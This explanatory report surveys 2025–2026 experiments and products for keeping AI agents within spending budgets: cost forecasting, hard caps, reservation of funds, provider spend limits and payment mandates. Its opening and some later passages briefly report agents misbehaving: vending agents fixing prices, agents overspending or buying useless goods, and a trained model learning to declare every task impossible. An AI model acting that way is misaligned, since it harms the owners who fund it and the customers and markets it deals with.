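Several cases fit neither explanation. Claudius sold goods too cheaply, the newspaper's agent bought the wrong things, and the DN42 agent rented servers for an impossible plan. The vending agents that fixed prices were pursuing the goal they had been given, but in a way that would be illegal for real shops in many countries. A spending cap would have helped in only some of these cases. The newspaper's agent couldn't lose much more than its $1,000, but a cap on purchases would not have stopped Claudius from selling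 tungsten below cost. Claudius needed a minimum price, as did the Amazon sellers whose goods went for a penny in 2014.

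## Can AI agents manage a budget? Experiments of 2025 and 2026

The newspaper's kiosk agent bought a live fish despite having a limited budget. One hope is that a capable agent, told how much money it has, will handle it as a careful employee would, pacing its spending, asking for more if the job turns out bigger than expected, and giving up in time if the job is impossible.

To do any of this, an agent needs to know roughly what the rest of its job will cost. In experiments so far, agents have mostly forecast this poorly. Telling them their budget has helped in some experiments and made no difference in others.

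### Forecasting the cost of a job

In June 2026, *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, Search-R1 consists of questions that take several searches to answer, and SWE-bench consists of reported faults in real software. The fourth is a simulated warehouse, where the agent orders stock for 24 weeks and must manage its money, time and storage space.

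An agent that pauses to estimate how much it will use consumes tokens in doing so, which changes the total. To avoid this, Lin and colleagues first recorded each agent working without a budget. They then showed the same model the record up to each step in turn, along with the amount used by that point. Each time, the model had to give a range for what it still needed or declare the task impossible.

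When a run had in fact succeeded, a range scored zero if the true remaining cost fell outside it. If the true cost fell inside, the score was

1 − (width of the range / true remaining cost),

or zero if that came out negative. Suppose an agent turned out to need another 1,000 tokens.

| Model's estimate | Contains 1,000? | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 to 1,100 | Yes | 200 | 0.8 |
| 700 to 1,300 | Yes | 600 | 0.4 |
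| 400 to 1,600 | Yes | 1,200 | 0 |
| 600 to 900 | No | 300 | 0 |
| "Impossible" | | | 0 |

The score heavily penalizes cautious estimates. The third estimate scores zero, even though an owner who used it to set a cap of 1,600 tokens would have been fine. A better measure for setting budgets is how often the estimated range contained the actual amount used, but the models did badly on that too. The best result was 50.2%, for Gemini in the warehouse, and 12 of the 20 combinations of model and environment were under 25%.

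In all 20 combinations, the models guessed too low more often than too high, and the weaker models underestimated more. Low guesses are more troublesome for an owner, because a cap based on one will cut off work that was going well.

Lin and colleagues found that in the warehouse, multiplying the average amount used per step by the number of steps left sometimes worked as well as the models' estimates. The models usually beat this calculation for storage space, but often not for money.

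How well a model did a task was a poor guide to how well it estimated the task's cost. Opus 4.7 answered the most Search-R1 questions correctly (75.8%), but Sonnet 4.6's ranges contained the true cost more often, at 36.5% against 23.1%. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between the two skills, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They are inconsistent about whether this figure refers to the ranges or to the predictions of success and failure. The warehouse also has no success rate, so it can't be included in the correlation. The published results for the other 15 combinations give about 0.45 on either measure, which is still a loose relationship and, with so few points, could be partly chance.

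### Giving up in time

On runs that would fail, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most warnings of failure came in the last 20%. On Search-R1, Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-5.2 never correctly declared a failing run impossible, though these runs lasted only two to four steps on average, so the models had little time to notice.

Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run the first time the model output "impossible" would still have saved between 28% (Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens used in failed runs. It would also have ended some runs that went on to succeed, lowering success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

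Alarms that came so late could still produce savings that large because a single alarm is enough to end a run. If a model has an independent 20% chance of raising the alarm at each of five steps, it will raise at least one in 67% of runs. The chance of at least one false alarm grows over a run in the same way.

Whether the rule is worth using depends on the value of a success. Suppose an owner starts 100 runs, of which 40 fail at a cost of $2 each. The rule saves $40, half the cost of the failures, but loses three successes, or one for about every $13 saved. That is worthwhile for sorting e-mails but not for fixing a fault in a payment system. The published savings also leave out the cost of asking the model for an estimate at every step, which requires it to reread the run so far.

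A separate, cheaper model may help decide when an agent should stop. *StopLoss* (2026) describes a small model, trained on finished programming runs and their outcomes, that monitors an agent and stops runs likely to fail. In one test it cut costs by 4.5% while keeping 99% of the successful runs. On a harder set of tasks it saved up to 31%, or 48% when built on a different base model. It was trained only on runs by GPT models and tested only on Python tasks, so it might do worse with other models or programming languages.

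None of these experiments let an agent ask its owner for a larger budget. An agent that underestimates its remaining costs would presumably ask too late, or for too little.

### What a hard cap costs

An owner who can't rely on an agent to stop can impose a hard cap, but the cap will also end some runs that would have succeeded. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, November 2026) measured that loss and separated the effect of enforcing a cap from the effect of telling the agent about it. The study used 5,835 runs with two small open models, qwen3-coder-30B and the much smaller qwen3-4B.

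Each task was a short program with a bug. The model submitted a complete corrected program, received the number of hidden tests passed, and could try again, up to ten times. The main comparison used the larger model on 136 programs, with four runs per program under each condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two attempts.

Without the cap, the model repaired the program in 73.5% of runs. With the cap, which the instructions didn't mention, it succeeded in 53.5%. Tokens used per solved task fell from 13,720 to 1,179. On a second, smaller set of programs, the success rate rose with the size of the cap, from 63.0% when it covered about one attempt to 82.4% when it covered four.

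The twelvefold saving depends heavily on a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens in the "uncapped" runs. A quarter of those runs, 136 in all, hit the ceiling, and they must account for roughly nine-tenths of the tokens used in the uncapped condition. With a ceiling of 20,000, the saving would have been closer to sixfold, and with no ceiling it could have been much larger.

An average cost per solved task also doesn't show how much the last few successes cost. The uncapped runs produced about 109 more repairs than the capped ones and used about 5.1 million more tokens, or 47,000 per extra repair. At $5 per million tokens, the price used in earlier examples, each extra repair cost 24 cents, so this cap is too low for an owner who would pay that much for a working program.

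### Whether to announce the cap

Nabi and colleagues expected an agent that knew about its cap to do at least as well as one that didn't, and to waste less. To test this, they added a sentence to the instructions that stated the token budget. In another condition, they added a placebo sentence of similar length that said only that the task belonged to a batch of automated evaluations.

| Cap enforced? | Added sentence | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per solved task |
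|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No | Budget | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Yes | Placebo | 60.7% | 992 |
| Yes | Budget | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Announcing the cap raised success by 4.4 points over a silent cap, but a placebo sentence with no budget information raised it by 7.2 points. The announcement therefore did 2.8 points worse than the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 points better. The true difference could be zero, but a large benefit from the budget information is very unlikely.

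It isn't clear why the placebo helped. Any change to a model's instructions can shift its answers a little, and the mention of evaluations may also have mattered. The experiment used only one placebo sentence, so it can't separate these explanations.

Other ways of giving the information did no better. A countdown of the remaining tokens after each attempt led to 58.0% success, against 58.7% for a meaningless log message in the same place. An early test with 54 runs per condition on the smaller set of programs had suggested a 7.4-point benefit from announcing the tightest cap. When Nabi and colleagues repeated the test on the larger set with 408 runs per condition, announcing the cap did 4.2 points worse than the placebo.

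These results depend almost entirely on qwen3-coder-30B. The smaller model solved 11.1% of its tasks without a cap and none with a cap, so announcing the cap had no chance to help it.

Short repairs also give an agent very few chances to manage its budget. Every reply was a whole program, and the cap covered about two. In a job lasting a hundred steps, an agent can skip a search, pick a cheaper tool or hand in a partial result while it still has money. Nabi and colleagues had planned to test a leading commercial model on larger software projects but had no budget for it.

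### Agents that did better when they saw their budget

A year earlier, Liu, Wang and colleagues at Google and two universities had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025). They gave web-search agents a limited number of searches and page visits. After each one, a small add-on called Budget Tracker showed the agent how many it had used and how many remained.

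The tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a set of hard research questions from 12.6% to 14.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 14.0%, with up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. The gains were small, but Liu and colleagues found improvements for all three models they tested, on all three sets of questions.

The unaided agents tended to spend too little. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether its limit was 30 or 100, then settled for an answer. Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system that planned its searches and checked its answers against the remaining budget. It nearly doubled Gemini's accuracy, to 24.6%, but cost about $1.10 a question instead of 10 cents. In these experiments, showing agents their budget partly encouraged them to spend it, which matters to an owner worried about a runaway bill.

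The most striking gain was in programming. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on 500 SWE-bench tasks with a cap of 50 tool calls per task. The tracker raised the model's success rate from 36.8% to 55.4%, while the average number of calls hardly changed (46.0 without it, 45.7 with it).

That is hard to reconcile with the placebo experiment, which found no benefit from budget information in programming tasks. The advice that came with the tracker could explain part of the difference. For search agents, it recommended three to five queries at a time if the budget was plentiful, and checking a single fact or finishing the answer if it was low. The programming agent got nearly the same instructions, adapted to its tools. Liu and colleagues did not test the advice and the numbers separately, and they had no placebo. If an irrelevant sentence can add 7 points, some of the 18.6-point gain may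 be unrelated to budgets.

The difference between the tasks probably matters more. Without the tracker, Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8% of tasks with 50 calls, 53.2% with 60 and 63.0% with 70, so many of its runs at the lowest cap must have been only a few calls short of a solution. An agent that knows it is running out of calls can stop investigating and submit its repair. In the placebo experiment, every reply was a complete program sent straight to the tests, so a warning couldn't save any unfinished work. Tool calls are also easier for a model to count than tokens.

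The two findings are therefore compatible. A visible budget is most likely to help on a long task where the agent has to decide when to finish, and least likely to help on a short one where it can only try again. A placebo experiment on long tasks would test this properly, and the one that Nabi and colleagues couldn't afford would have come close. Showing an agent its remaining calls costs almost nothing, provided that a hard cap enforces the limit.

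### Whether a bigger budget changes what agents buy

An agent can also save money by choosing cheaper tools. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 304 tasks in which every tool had a price in made-up units. A keyword search cost 18, reading a document 22, a web search 70 and a thorough search by a specialised research agent 260. The cheap tools were enough for some tasks, but others required the research agent.

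A fixed rule can look like good judgement on such a test if it suits most of the tasks. Wu and colleagues wrote a simple program that always bought the expensive research and was then given the correct answer. It succeeded on 76.3% of all tasks, but on only 12.2% of those in which the agent should have saved money.

Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same 115 tasks with three different budgets to see whether a real agent responds to its budget. Each task needed the expensive research, and reaching the answer took about 322 units in total.

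| Budget | Could it afford the answer? | Tasks where GPT-5.4 bought the research |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | No | 0 of 115 |
| 370 | Yes | 1 of 115 |
| 644 | Yes, with plenty left | 3 of 115 |

GPT-5.4 spent little because it gave up or answered from memory. It used no tools in 64% to 79% of these runs, so its low spending is weak evidence about whether it weighed the price of the research.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake on 72 tasks that the cheap tools could solve. When its budget rose from 90 to 480 units, its average spending rose from 116 to 248, and it bought the unnecessary research in 19.4% of tasks, up from 1.4%. Claude Sonnet's spending also rose with its budget, from 122 to 191 units. Both models overspent the smallest budget on average, which was possible because the budget was only an instruction.

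Wu and colleagues varied the budgets but not the prices, so their experiment can't show whether an agent would switch tools if one became more expensive. They also ran each task only once at each budget. This matters little for the GPT-5.4 result, which is very lopsided, but smaller differences could be noise.

### Newer models and shared budgets

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of six problems to solve from one shared budget, so an agent that spent too long on the first problem had less left for the other five. They tested GPT-5.5 (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and four Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 (June 2026). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these experiments to work under a visible, enforced budget.

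Wang and colleagues first measured how much each model used on a whole set with no limit, then allowed it 20% or 80% of that. They also ran every problem separately at several budget levels and used the results to calculate how many of the six problems the model could have solved by dividing the shared budget in the best possible way. These are the averages at the 20% level when the models could use tools.

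| | GPT-5.5 solved | GPT-5.5's best split | Opus 4.8 solved | Opus 4.8's best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.64 | 4.96 | 4.46 | 4.46 |
| Programming | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 3.56 |
| Abstract reasoning | 1.80 | 4.92 | 3.77 | 3.88 |

Opus 4.8 divided its budget almost perfectly in mathematics and abstract reasoning but wasted much of it in programming. GPT-5.5 did the reverse. The calculated split is based on hindsight about which problems the model can solve and how much of the budget each one takes, so no real agent could match it every time. But hindsight doesn't explain why the same model comes close to that split in one subject and falls far short in another.

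GPT-5.5 did much better with more money. With 80% of its usual budget, it solved 4.72 of the six reasoning problems, out of a possible 5.24. But Wang and colleagues found no run in which it substantially changed its plan in response to what it had learned, although it could see its remaining budget throughout. Opus 4.8 and three of the Chinese models made such changes in 38.5% to 63.4% of their runs.

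A model's general ability, measured by an index that combines more than fifty tests, did not predict how well it divided a budget. Later models' gains in mathematics or programming therefore don't show that they have solved the problem. None of these experiments tested Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran competing vending machines, or any newer model.

### Acting on the budget for the model, or training it to

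Instead of hoping that a model will respond to its remaining budget, a developer can write a program that does. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, had a model pursue several lines of enquiry at once and score how promising each one was. A separate program then chose which line to continue, at random but with the odds weighted by

score^(1/r),

where r is the fraction of the budget left. Suppose one line scores 0.8 and another 0.4. With the full budget, r is 1 and the better line has a 67% chance of being chosen. With a quarter left, the scores are raised to the fourth power, and its chance rises to 94%. The search starts broad and narrows as the money runs out, whether or not the model understands the number.

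On four sets of questions, adding this weighting to the search raised the open model GPT-OSS-20B's share of exactly correct answers from 30.9% to 38.8%. The budget contained useful information in this case, and a few lines of code were enough to use it.

Training can also make a model respond to its budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models to operate simulated phone apps and similar services. Before training, the models were told their total and remaining budget at every step, but with 36 steps allowed, the larger one finished only 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%.

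Lamb and colleagues then compared ways of rewarding the models during training. A simple method that gave credit only for tasks solved within budget worked surprisingly well. Another penalized any overspending, even if the model solved the task. Models trained this way generally stayed within budget most reliably but solved somewhat fewer tasks, perhaps because they became too hesitant near the limit.

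Besides stopping early, the larger trained model made more app requests per step when it had fewer steps, about 1.9 with 10 steps compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. A version trained on the same tasks with no reward for staying within budget made about one request per step regardless of how many steps it had. The trained models' improvement also carried over to budgets and tasks not used in training.

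The ability to forecast costs seems to transfer less well between tasks. Lin and colleagues trained small models to estimate their remaining costs, and a model trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of its score on another. One model, trained by trial and error without first seeing worked examples, sometimes learned to call every task impossible.

No method that Lamb and colleagues tried kept a model within budget every time. An owner with a strict limit still needs something outside the model to enforce it.

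## Limits built for AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Developers have built limits outside the model at several levels. The narrowest apply to a single run, while others apply to a customer's account with a model provider or to an agent's payment to a seller. Some check spending in advance, as the US trading rule requires, and others count it afterwards.

### Reserving the most a call could cost

A program can work out roughly the most that a call could cost, because it has the text it is about to send and can tell the provider how long the reply may be:

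reserve = estimated input tokens × input price + maximum reply tokens × output price.

In Khan's method, the program compares this reserve with the money left in the budget. If the reserve is larger, the program refuses the call without contacting the provider. Otherwise it subtracts the reserve, makes the call, and puts back the difference once the provider reports the actual usage.

Suppose a run has $1.00 left and is about to send 20,000 tokens at $5 per million, with a reply of up to 4,000 tokens at $25 per million. The program reserves 20 cents, which leaves 80 cents. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens, the call costs 12.5 cents, and the program returns 7.5 cents to the budget.

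The money spent plus the money reserved can never exceed the budget, so spending stays within it as long as each reserve is the most its call can cost. Similarly, the European trading rule requires firms to count an order towards their limits as soon as they send it. Khan's program also keeps the whole reserve if a call fails, so a loop that retries failing calls uses up the budget sooner than its charges alone would.

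Khan compared this method with five existing tools on a retry loop with a two-cent cap. Over 30 trials each, the existing tools exceeded the cap every time and Khan's program never did. Three of those tools limited only the number of steps. The other two counted spending, but only after each reply, so they always allowed one call too many. With a single agent, a four-line counter that used the same estimate did as well as Khan's full program, so the benefit comes from checking the estimate before each call.

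A program can also keep a perfect record by doing no work. In another test, with a cap of about half a cent, Khan's program stayed within budget by refusing to make even the first call.

### Several agents drawing on one budget

Khan then had three agents each make one call at the same time from a shared budget. Each call cost $0.00023 and needed a reserve of $0.00031.

| How the agents shared the budget | Cap | Calls made | Total spent | Trials over the cap |
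|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | $0.00060 | 3 of 3 | $0.00069 | 30 of 30 |
| Locked counter | $0.00060 | 1 of 3 | $0.00023 | 0 of 30 |
| Split equally in advance | $0.00060 | 0 of 3 | $0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split equally in advance | $0.00100 | 3 of 3 | $0.00069 | 0 of 30 |

The uncoordinated agents all read the same balance, so all three calls went ahead. A lock lets only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. After the first reservation, $0.00029 remained, too little for a second. If the program had made the other agents wait for the first refund instead of refusing them, one more could have made its call.

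The sums are tiny, and Khan set the model to give nearly identical replies each time, so the 30 trials show how the fault works but not how often it occurs. The uncoordinated agents overspent only when three calls cost more than the cap. The overshoot can grow with the number of agents, since ten agents that check the same balance at once could together spend up to ten times what is left.

Microsoft found a simpler version of this fault while building TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agents, which it described in August 2026. A research agent passed its findings to a second agent, which summarised them. The two shared a $2 budget, but each kept its own count of spending, so together they could have spent $4. The system had passed every test before Microsoft noticed the mistake and moved the count to one shared ledger.

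In its default mode, TokenOps may still let agents exceed the budget. To save time, each agent reads a local copy of the count and updates the shared ledger just after its call, so agents working at the same time could repeat the fault in Khan's test. A stricter mode reads the ledger before every call, which adds a short network delay.

### What the reserve costs, and what it misses

Khan's default reserves averaged four to six times the actual cost, because the program estimates token counts from text length and adds a safety margin. In a live trial with a five-cent cap, it completed 22 of 40 small tasks and refused the rest after spending 4.04 cents. Each task cost about 0.18 cents but needed a reserve of about 1.04 cents, so the program refused further tasks even though the remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for five more.

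A single agent leaves at most about one reserve unspent, which hardly matters in a $50 budget. Cautious reserves tie up more money when many agents work at once. If 20 agents each make a 10-cent call and reserve five times that amount, they hold $10 to spend $2.

The problem was also smaller for a typical call than on average. The median reserve in Khan's largest sample was about 2.5 times the cost of the call, and an adaptive version lowered it only to 2.1 times. Asking the provider to count the tokens before each call brought reserves to within about 10% of the cost, but added roughly one to two seconds per call.

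Hidden reasoning is a more serious problem, because it can make the reserve too small. Many models produce reasoning that the customer pays for but never sees, and Khan warns that the maximum reply length does not limit it. If the model in the earlier example produced 20,000 hidden tokens, they would add 50 cents to a call for which the program had reserved 20 cents. Khan reports that first estimates for such models have been wrong by a factor of ten. The owner has to limit the reasoning through the provider's settings and treat the reserve as a backup.

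### Budgets that pause a session

Anthropic also runs agents on its own servers and lets the owner set a dollar budget for each session. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the platform checks the session's spending before each model request and starts no new ones once spending reaches the budget. It doesn't reserve money for requests, so one that begins just under the limit runs to completion even if it exceeds the budget. If several agents share a session, each can go over by one request.

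*Budgets*, a tutorial by Avilla (2026), gave an agent a deliberately low cap of ten cents to write a report on a software market. The agent paused at 12 cents, after less than 14 seconds of work, and had written nothing. It had made ten web searches, which Anthropic prices at one cent each, so they were probably most of the bill. One model request seems to have started all ten. An overshoot of one request can therefore be large if that request starts many paid actions.

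Avilla raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83. Pausing preserves the agent's files and history, so the owner doesn't have to pay for the same work twice. Pausing would have been less useful for the DN42 agent, because AWS would have kept charging for the rented servers while the agent was paused.

Each new session gets its own budget, so the total across sessions has no limit. The owner has to set the budget when creating the session and cannot restore it after removing it.

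Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, also lets owners limit the cost, tokens or time of a run or of particular agents, and the first limit reached stops the run. GitHub's *Configure a session limit* describes a limit for its Copilot programming agent that prompts the user to decide what to do when the allowance runs out, which works only if someone is there to respond.

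### Account limits at the model providers

Most providers also limit what an account can spend in a month. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both alerts and a hard limit. The customer enters a monthly amount for the whole organisation or for one project, but this amount doesn't block spending unless they also turn on "Enforce a hard limit".

OpenAI has changed what happens when spending reaches this amount. Willison (2024) welcomed a project cap above which OpenAI rejected any request. Later, in *Project limits not being respected*, a customer wrote that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the limits now only triggered notifications. A customer who set a cap in 2024 could therefore have lost a hard limit without changing anything.

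| Limit | Who sets it | When spending reaches it | Spending past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alert | Customer | OpenAI sends a message | Continues |
| OpenAI hard limit | Customer | OpenAI refuses requests | "Slightly" over |
| Anthropic monthly cap | Anthropic | Anthropic pauses use until next month | Anthropic gives no figure |
| Anthropic spend limit | Customer | Anthropic refuses requests | Anthropic gives no figure |
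| Google project cap for Gemini models | Customer | Google pauses the service | About ten minutes of use |

Anthropic's monthly spending cap is on by default for most customers, unlike the caps that Google Cloud and AWS introduced in 2026. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists caps of $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's tier. Customers can set lower limits for the organisation or for a workspace, which is a section of the account with its own keys. A limit on the default workspace may miss some spending, including the cost of agent sessions that run on Anthropic's servers. The organisation's limit covers all of it.

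Anthropic also limits how many tokens a customer can use per minute, which restricts how fast a runaway agent can spend. On the lowest standard tier, Claude Opus 5.5 can read 2 million new tokens a minute and write 400,000. At the prices in the earlier example, that comes to $20 a minute, so an agent could use up the $500 cap in 25 minutes. A separate limit stops a customer's use from rising by more than a fixed amount each minute, so a loop that doubled its calls every minute would hit that limit and its spending could then grow only steadily.

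Companies can route their developers' requests through a gateway, a program that checks each developer's spending before passing a request on. Anthropic's gateway assigns a standard price to any model it does not recognise. This is safer than replacing a missing price with −1, as Citigroup's software did. But the gateway lets a request through by default if it cannot reach its spending records within two seconds. A company that wants a hard cap has to change that setting and accept that its developers may be unable to work during a database fault.

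These account limits check each new request against the spending recorded so far. The US trading rule is stricter because a broker has to block the order that would take a customer over the limit, while a model provider typically lets such a request through and blocks the next one.

### A cap that acted four days late, and a wallet that refilled itself

Google's project spending caps apply to customers who pay for its Gemini models by use. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* warns that the caps take about ten minutes to act and that the customer pays for any spending over the limit. One customer describes a much longer delay in a forum post, *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*. This is one person's account, though others in the thread reported research runs that never finished, and one said Google had billed them.

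The customer set an €8 cap and gave a document of about 65,000 tokens to a preview version of Google's research agent. The run showed an error and no charges, so the customer assumed it had ended. Four days later, Google e-mailed to say it had paused the service, and the customer owed €138. The bill listed more than 26 million input tokens, equivalent to reading the document 400 times, or about once every 14 minutes for 92 hours. Google refunded part of the bill, but the customer still paid about €26.

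At the average rate, spending would have passed €8 after about five hours, and ten more minutes would have cost around 25 cents. The most likely explanation is that Google did not record the charges until the run ended, so there was no recorded spending to trigger the cap. Reserving the money at the start would not have depended on those records.

A prepaid wallet that refills itself can fail to limit spending even when the billing works correctly, as Maxio's did. Branden Jenkins, Maxio's chief executive, told Lichtenberg that many of his staff hit limits and had to ask for approval, but that he had none. He was using the agent himself, from his phone at dinner, so a person's involvement did not prevent the waste. Limiting refills would have capped spending and kept the convenience of automatic refills. A wallet that starts with $1,000 and can add another $1,000 only once a month limits the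 month's spending to $2,000.

### Whether a monthly cap can stop one bad run

OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse requests partway through a run, so Microsoft overstates the delay when it argues that a monthly cap cannot stop a runaway because it acts on a total known only after the run has finished. But Microsoft is right that a monthly total is a poor measure of one run. If a company has a $3,000 monthly cap and its runs normally cost $1, a run that costs $50 goes unnoticed. On the first of the month, a runaway could spend the full $3,000 and leave every other agent without money for weeks. On the last day, with $2,950 already spent, the cap would stop the same runaway after $50.

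Shorter limit periods reduce this problem, and Anthropic now lets customers set daily and weekly limits as well as monthly ones. With a limit of $100 a day, the runaway would cost the company $100 no matter what day of the month it happened, but reaching the limit would still stop the company's other agents until midnight.

TokenOps instead gives every run its own budget and tries to change the agent's behaviour before stopping it. When a run has spent about 80% of its budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with the information it already has. If an agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same result, TokenOps inserts a correction. If that fails, it halts the run. Ordinary code makes these decisions because Microsoft did not want an agent to decide whether to stop itself.

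In 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents. The share of runs that finished under their cap rose from 67% to 96%, but almost any system that holds down spending would raise that share somewhat. Microsoft did not report a comparison with a simple hard cap. It also acknowledges that TokenOps cannot determine whether an answer is correct, so a cheaper run may have produced a worse one.

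Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen raise the opposite complaint, that usage limits can waste money. Users say much of what they spend goes to replies that a limit cuts off. If a task needs $2 and a cap ends it at $1.80 with nothing usable, the owner has lost $1.80 to avoid spending 20 cents. Pausing the task avoids most of that loss, provided someone promptly decides whether to continue.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen favour dividing the money better from the start. In an experiment they describe, a model estimated how much each part of a project would improve with more spending, and a conventional algorithm then divided the budget. This preserved more of the project's quality than letting a model divide the money itself, and the advantage was largest when the budget was tightest. The method doesn't help when the estimates are badly wrong, as agents' forecasts of their own costs often are.

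### Permission to make a payment

An agent's purchases from other companies need limits of their own. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), designed to let an agent prove that a person authorised its purchase. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, has since taken over standardising it.

A buyer who won't be present for a purchase signs a set of conditions, called a mandate, in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. According to Eco, a payments firm, a mandate can restrict the budget, the sellers, the goods, the dates and how often the agent may buy. When the agent finds tickets, it signs a final version of the mandate for that purchase. The merchant checks the goods against the buyer's conditions, and the company that supplies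 the payment details checks the payment. If either check fails, the purchase should not go ahead.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code, not a language model, to make these checks, and treats the agent as a potential attacker. It also recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows. AP2 is closer to the trading rule than any other limit on AI agents. Other companies check each purchase before the money moves, and the agent does not control those checks, just as a broker's customer does not control the broker's checks. But AP2 is voluntary, while the trading rule is law, with yearly reviews and fines.

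One of AP2's rules seems to rely on the agent's cooperation. To prevent an agent from buying from several merchants with one permission, the rule bars it from presenting a mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. A merchant can't enforce this alone, because it handles only its own sale. The company that supplies the payment details would have to keep a record of the mandates it had already accepted. Otherwise, two $1,000 purchases could both pass, as the simultaneous calls did in Khan's uncoordinated test.

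A mandate also restricts only what the buyer specifies. An example mandate in AP2's earlier documents is for "some cool red shoes in my size" that can be returned for a refund. It has an expiry time but no maximum price.

Mandates suit goods with a fixed price. They would have done little to limit the DN42 agent's server bill, because AWS charged the card only after the agent had used the servers. Refusing a payment at that point doesn't cancel the debt, as Milkie Way learned when its card was declined.

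### Card credentials and x402

Card networks can issue a credential for an agent to use in place of the card number. Under AP2, the company that supplies the credential must restrict it suitably, and the merchant's payment processor must check that it fits the purchase. According to PayPal, the network and the card issuer can also see from the mandate that an agent is buying and whether the human buyer is present. The issuer can use this information when deciding whether to approve the payment, though the information does not itself impose a limit.

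The x402 protocol is designed for small automatic purchases, usually in cryptocurrency. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a standard web server reply. When an agent makes a request, the seller replies with a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment of that amount to that seller, and the agent repeats its request. The signed payment is valid only for a short time.

The agent therefore gets a price before it commits any money, unlike with a model call. But x402 doesn't limit total spending, which depends on the wallet. Khan describes a payment service, ATXP, that refuses further requests once the wallet is empty, although a request already in progress can still exceed the balance. An agent with $20 in its wallet can lose about $20, or more if the wallet refills automatically.

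There is less evidence for these payment limits than for Khan's reserves, which Khan tested with live calls. AP2's published sample programs for card and x402 purchases show how the messages work but do not measure how often the checks stop a wrong purchase. Fortune (2026) reported in March that companies working on agent payments still hoped to prove the business was viable by growing it a thousandfold that year.

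### Who pays for a wrong purchase

When an agent overspends on model calls, the customer usually pays. Google says so in its description of project caps, and its support staff told the customer with the 92-hour run that managing the service was a "shared responsibility". It is less settled who pays for an agent's mistaken purchase from a seller, because the buyer, the agent's developer, the merchant or a payment company could be at fault.

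AP2's signed mandates and receipts provide evidence for such disputes by recording what the buyer allowed and what the agent bought. The AP2 specification leaves the process for resolving disputes to others. *Protocol Deep Dive* describes a table in the original version that set out who might be liable in cases such as an agent picking the wrong item, but the table was only illustrative.

The record should help most when a purchase breaks the buyer's conditions. If a buyer set a limit of $100 and the agent paid $300, the merchant or the payment company should have refused the sale, and the signed record proves what the limit was. The record helps less when the agent stays within the conditions but buys something useless. A kiosk agent with permission to spend $1,000 on stock could buy a live fish, and the record would show that the owner authorised it. The owner would probably bear that loss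 unless the seller accepted a return, so requiring refundable goods may protect a buyer better than a lower price limit.

When the payments firm MoonPay introduced PayBox, a wallet for AI agents, in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear how PayBox would handle mistaken or fraudulent purchases.
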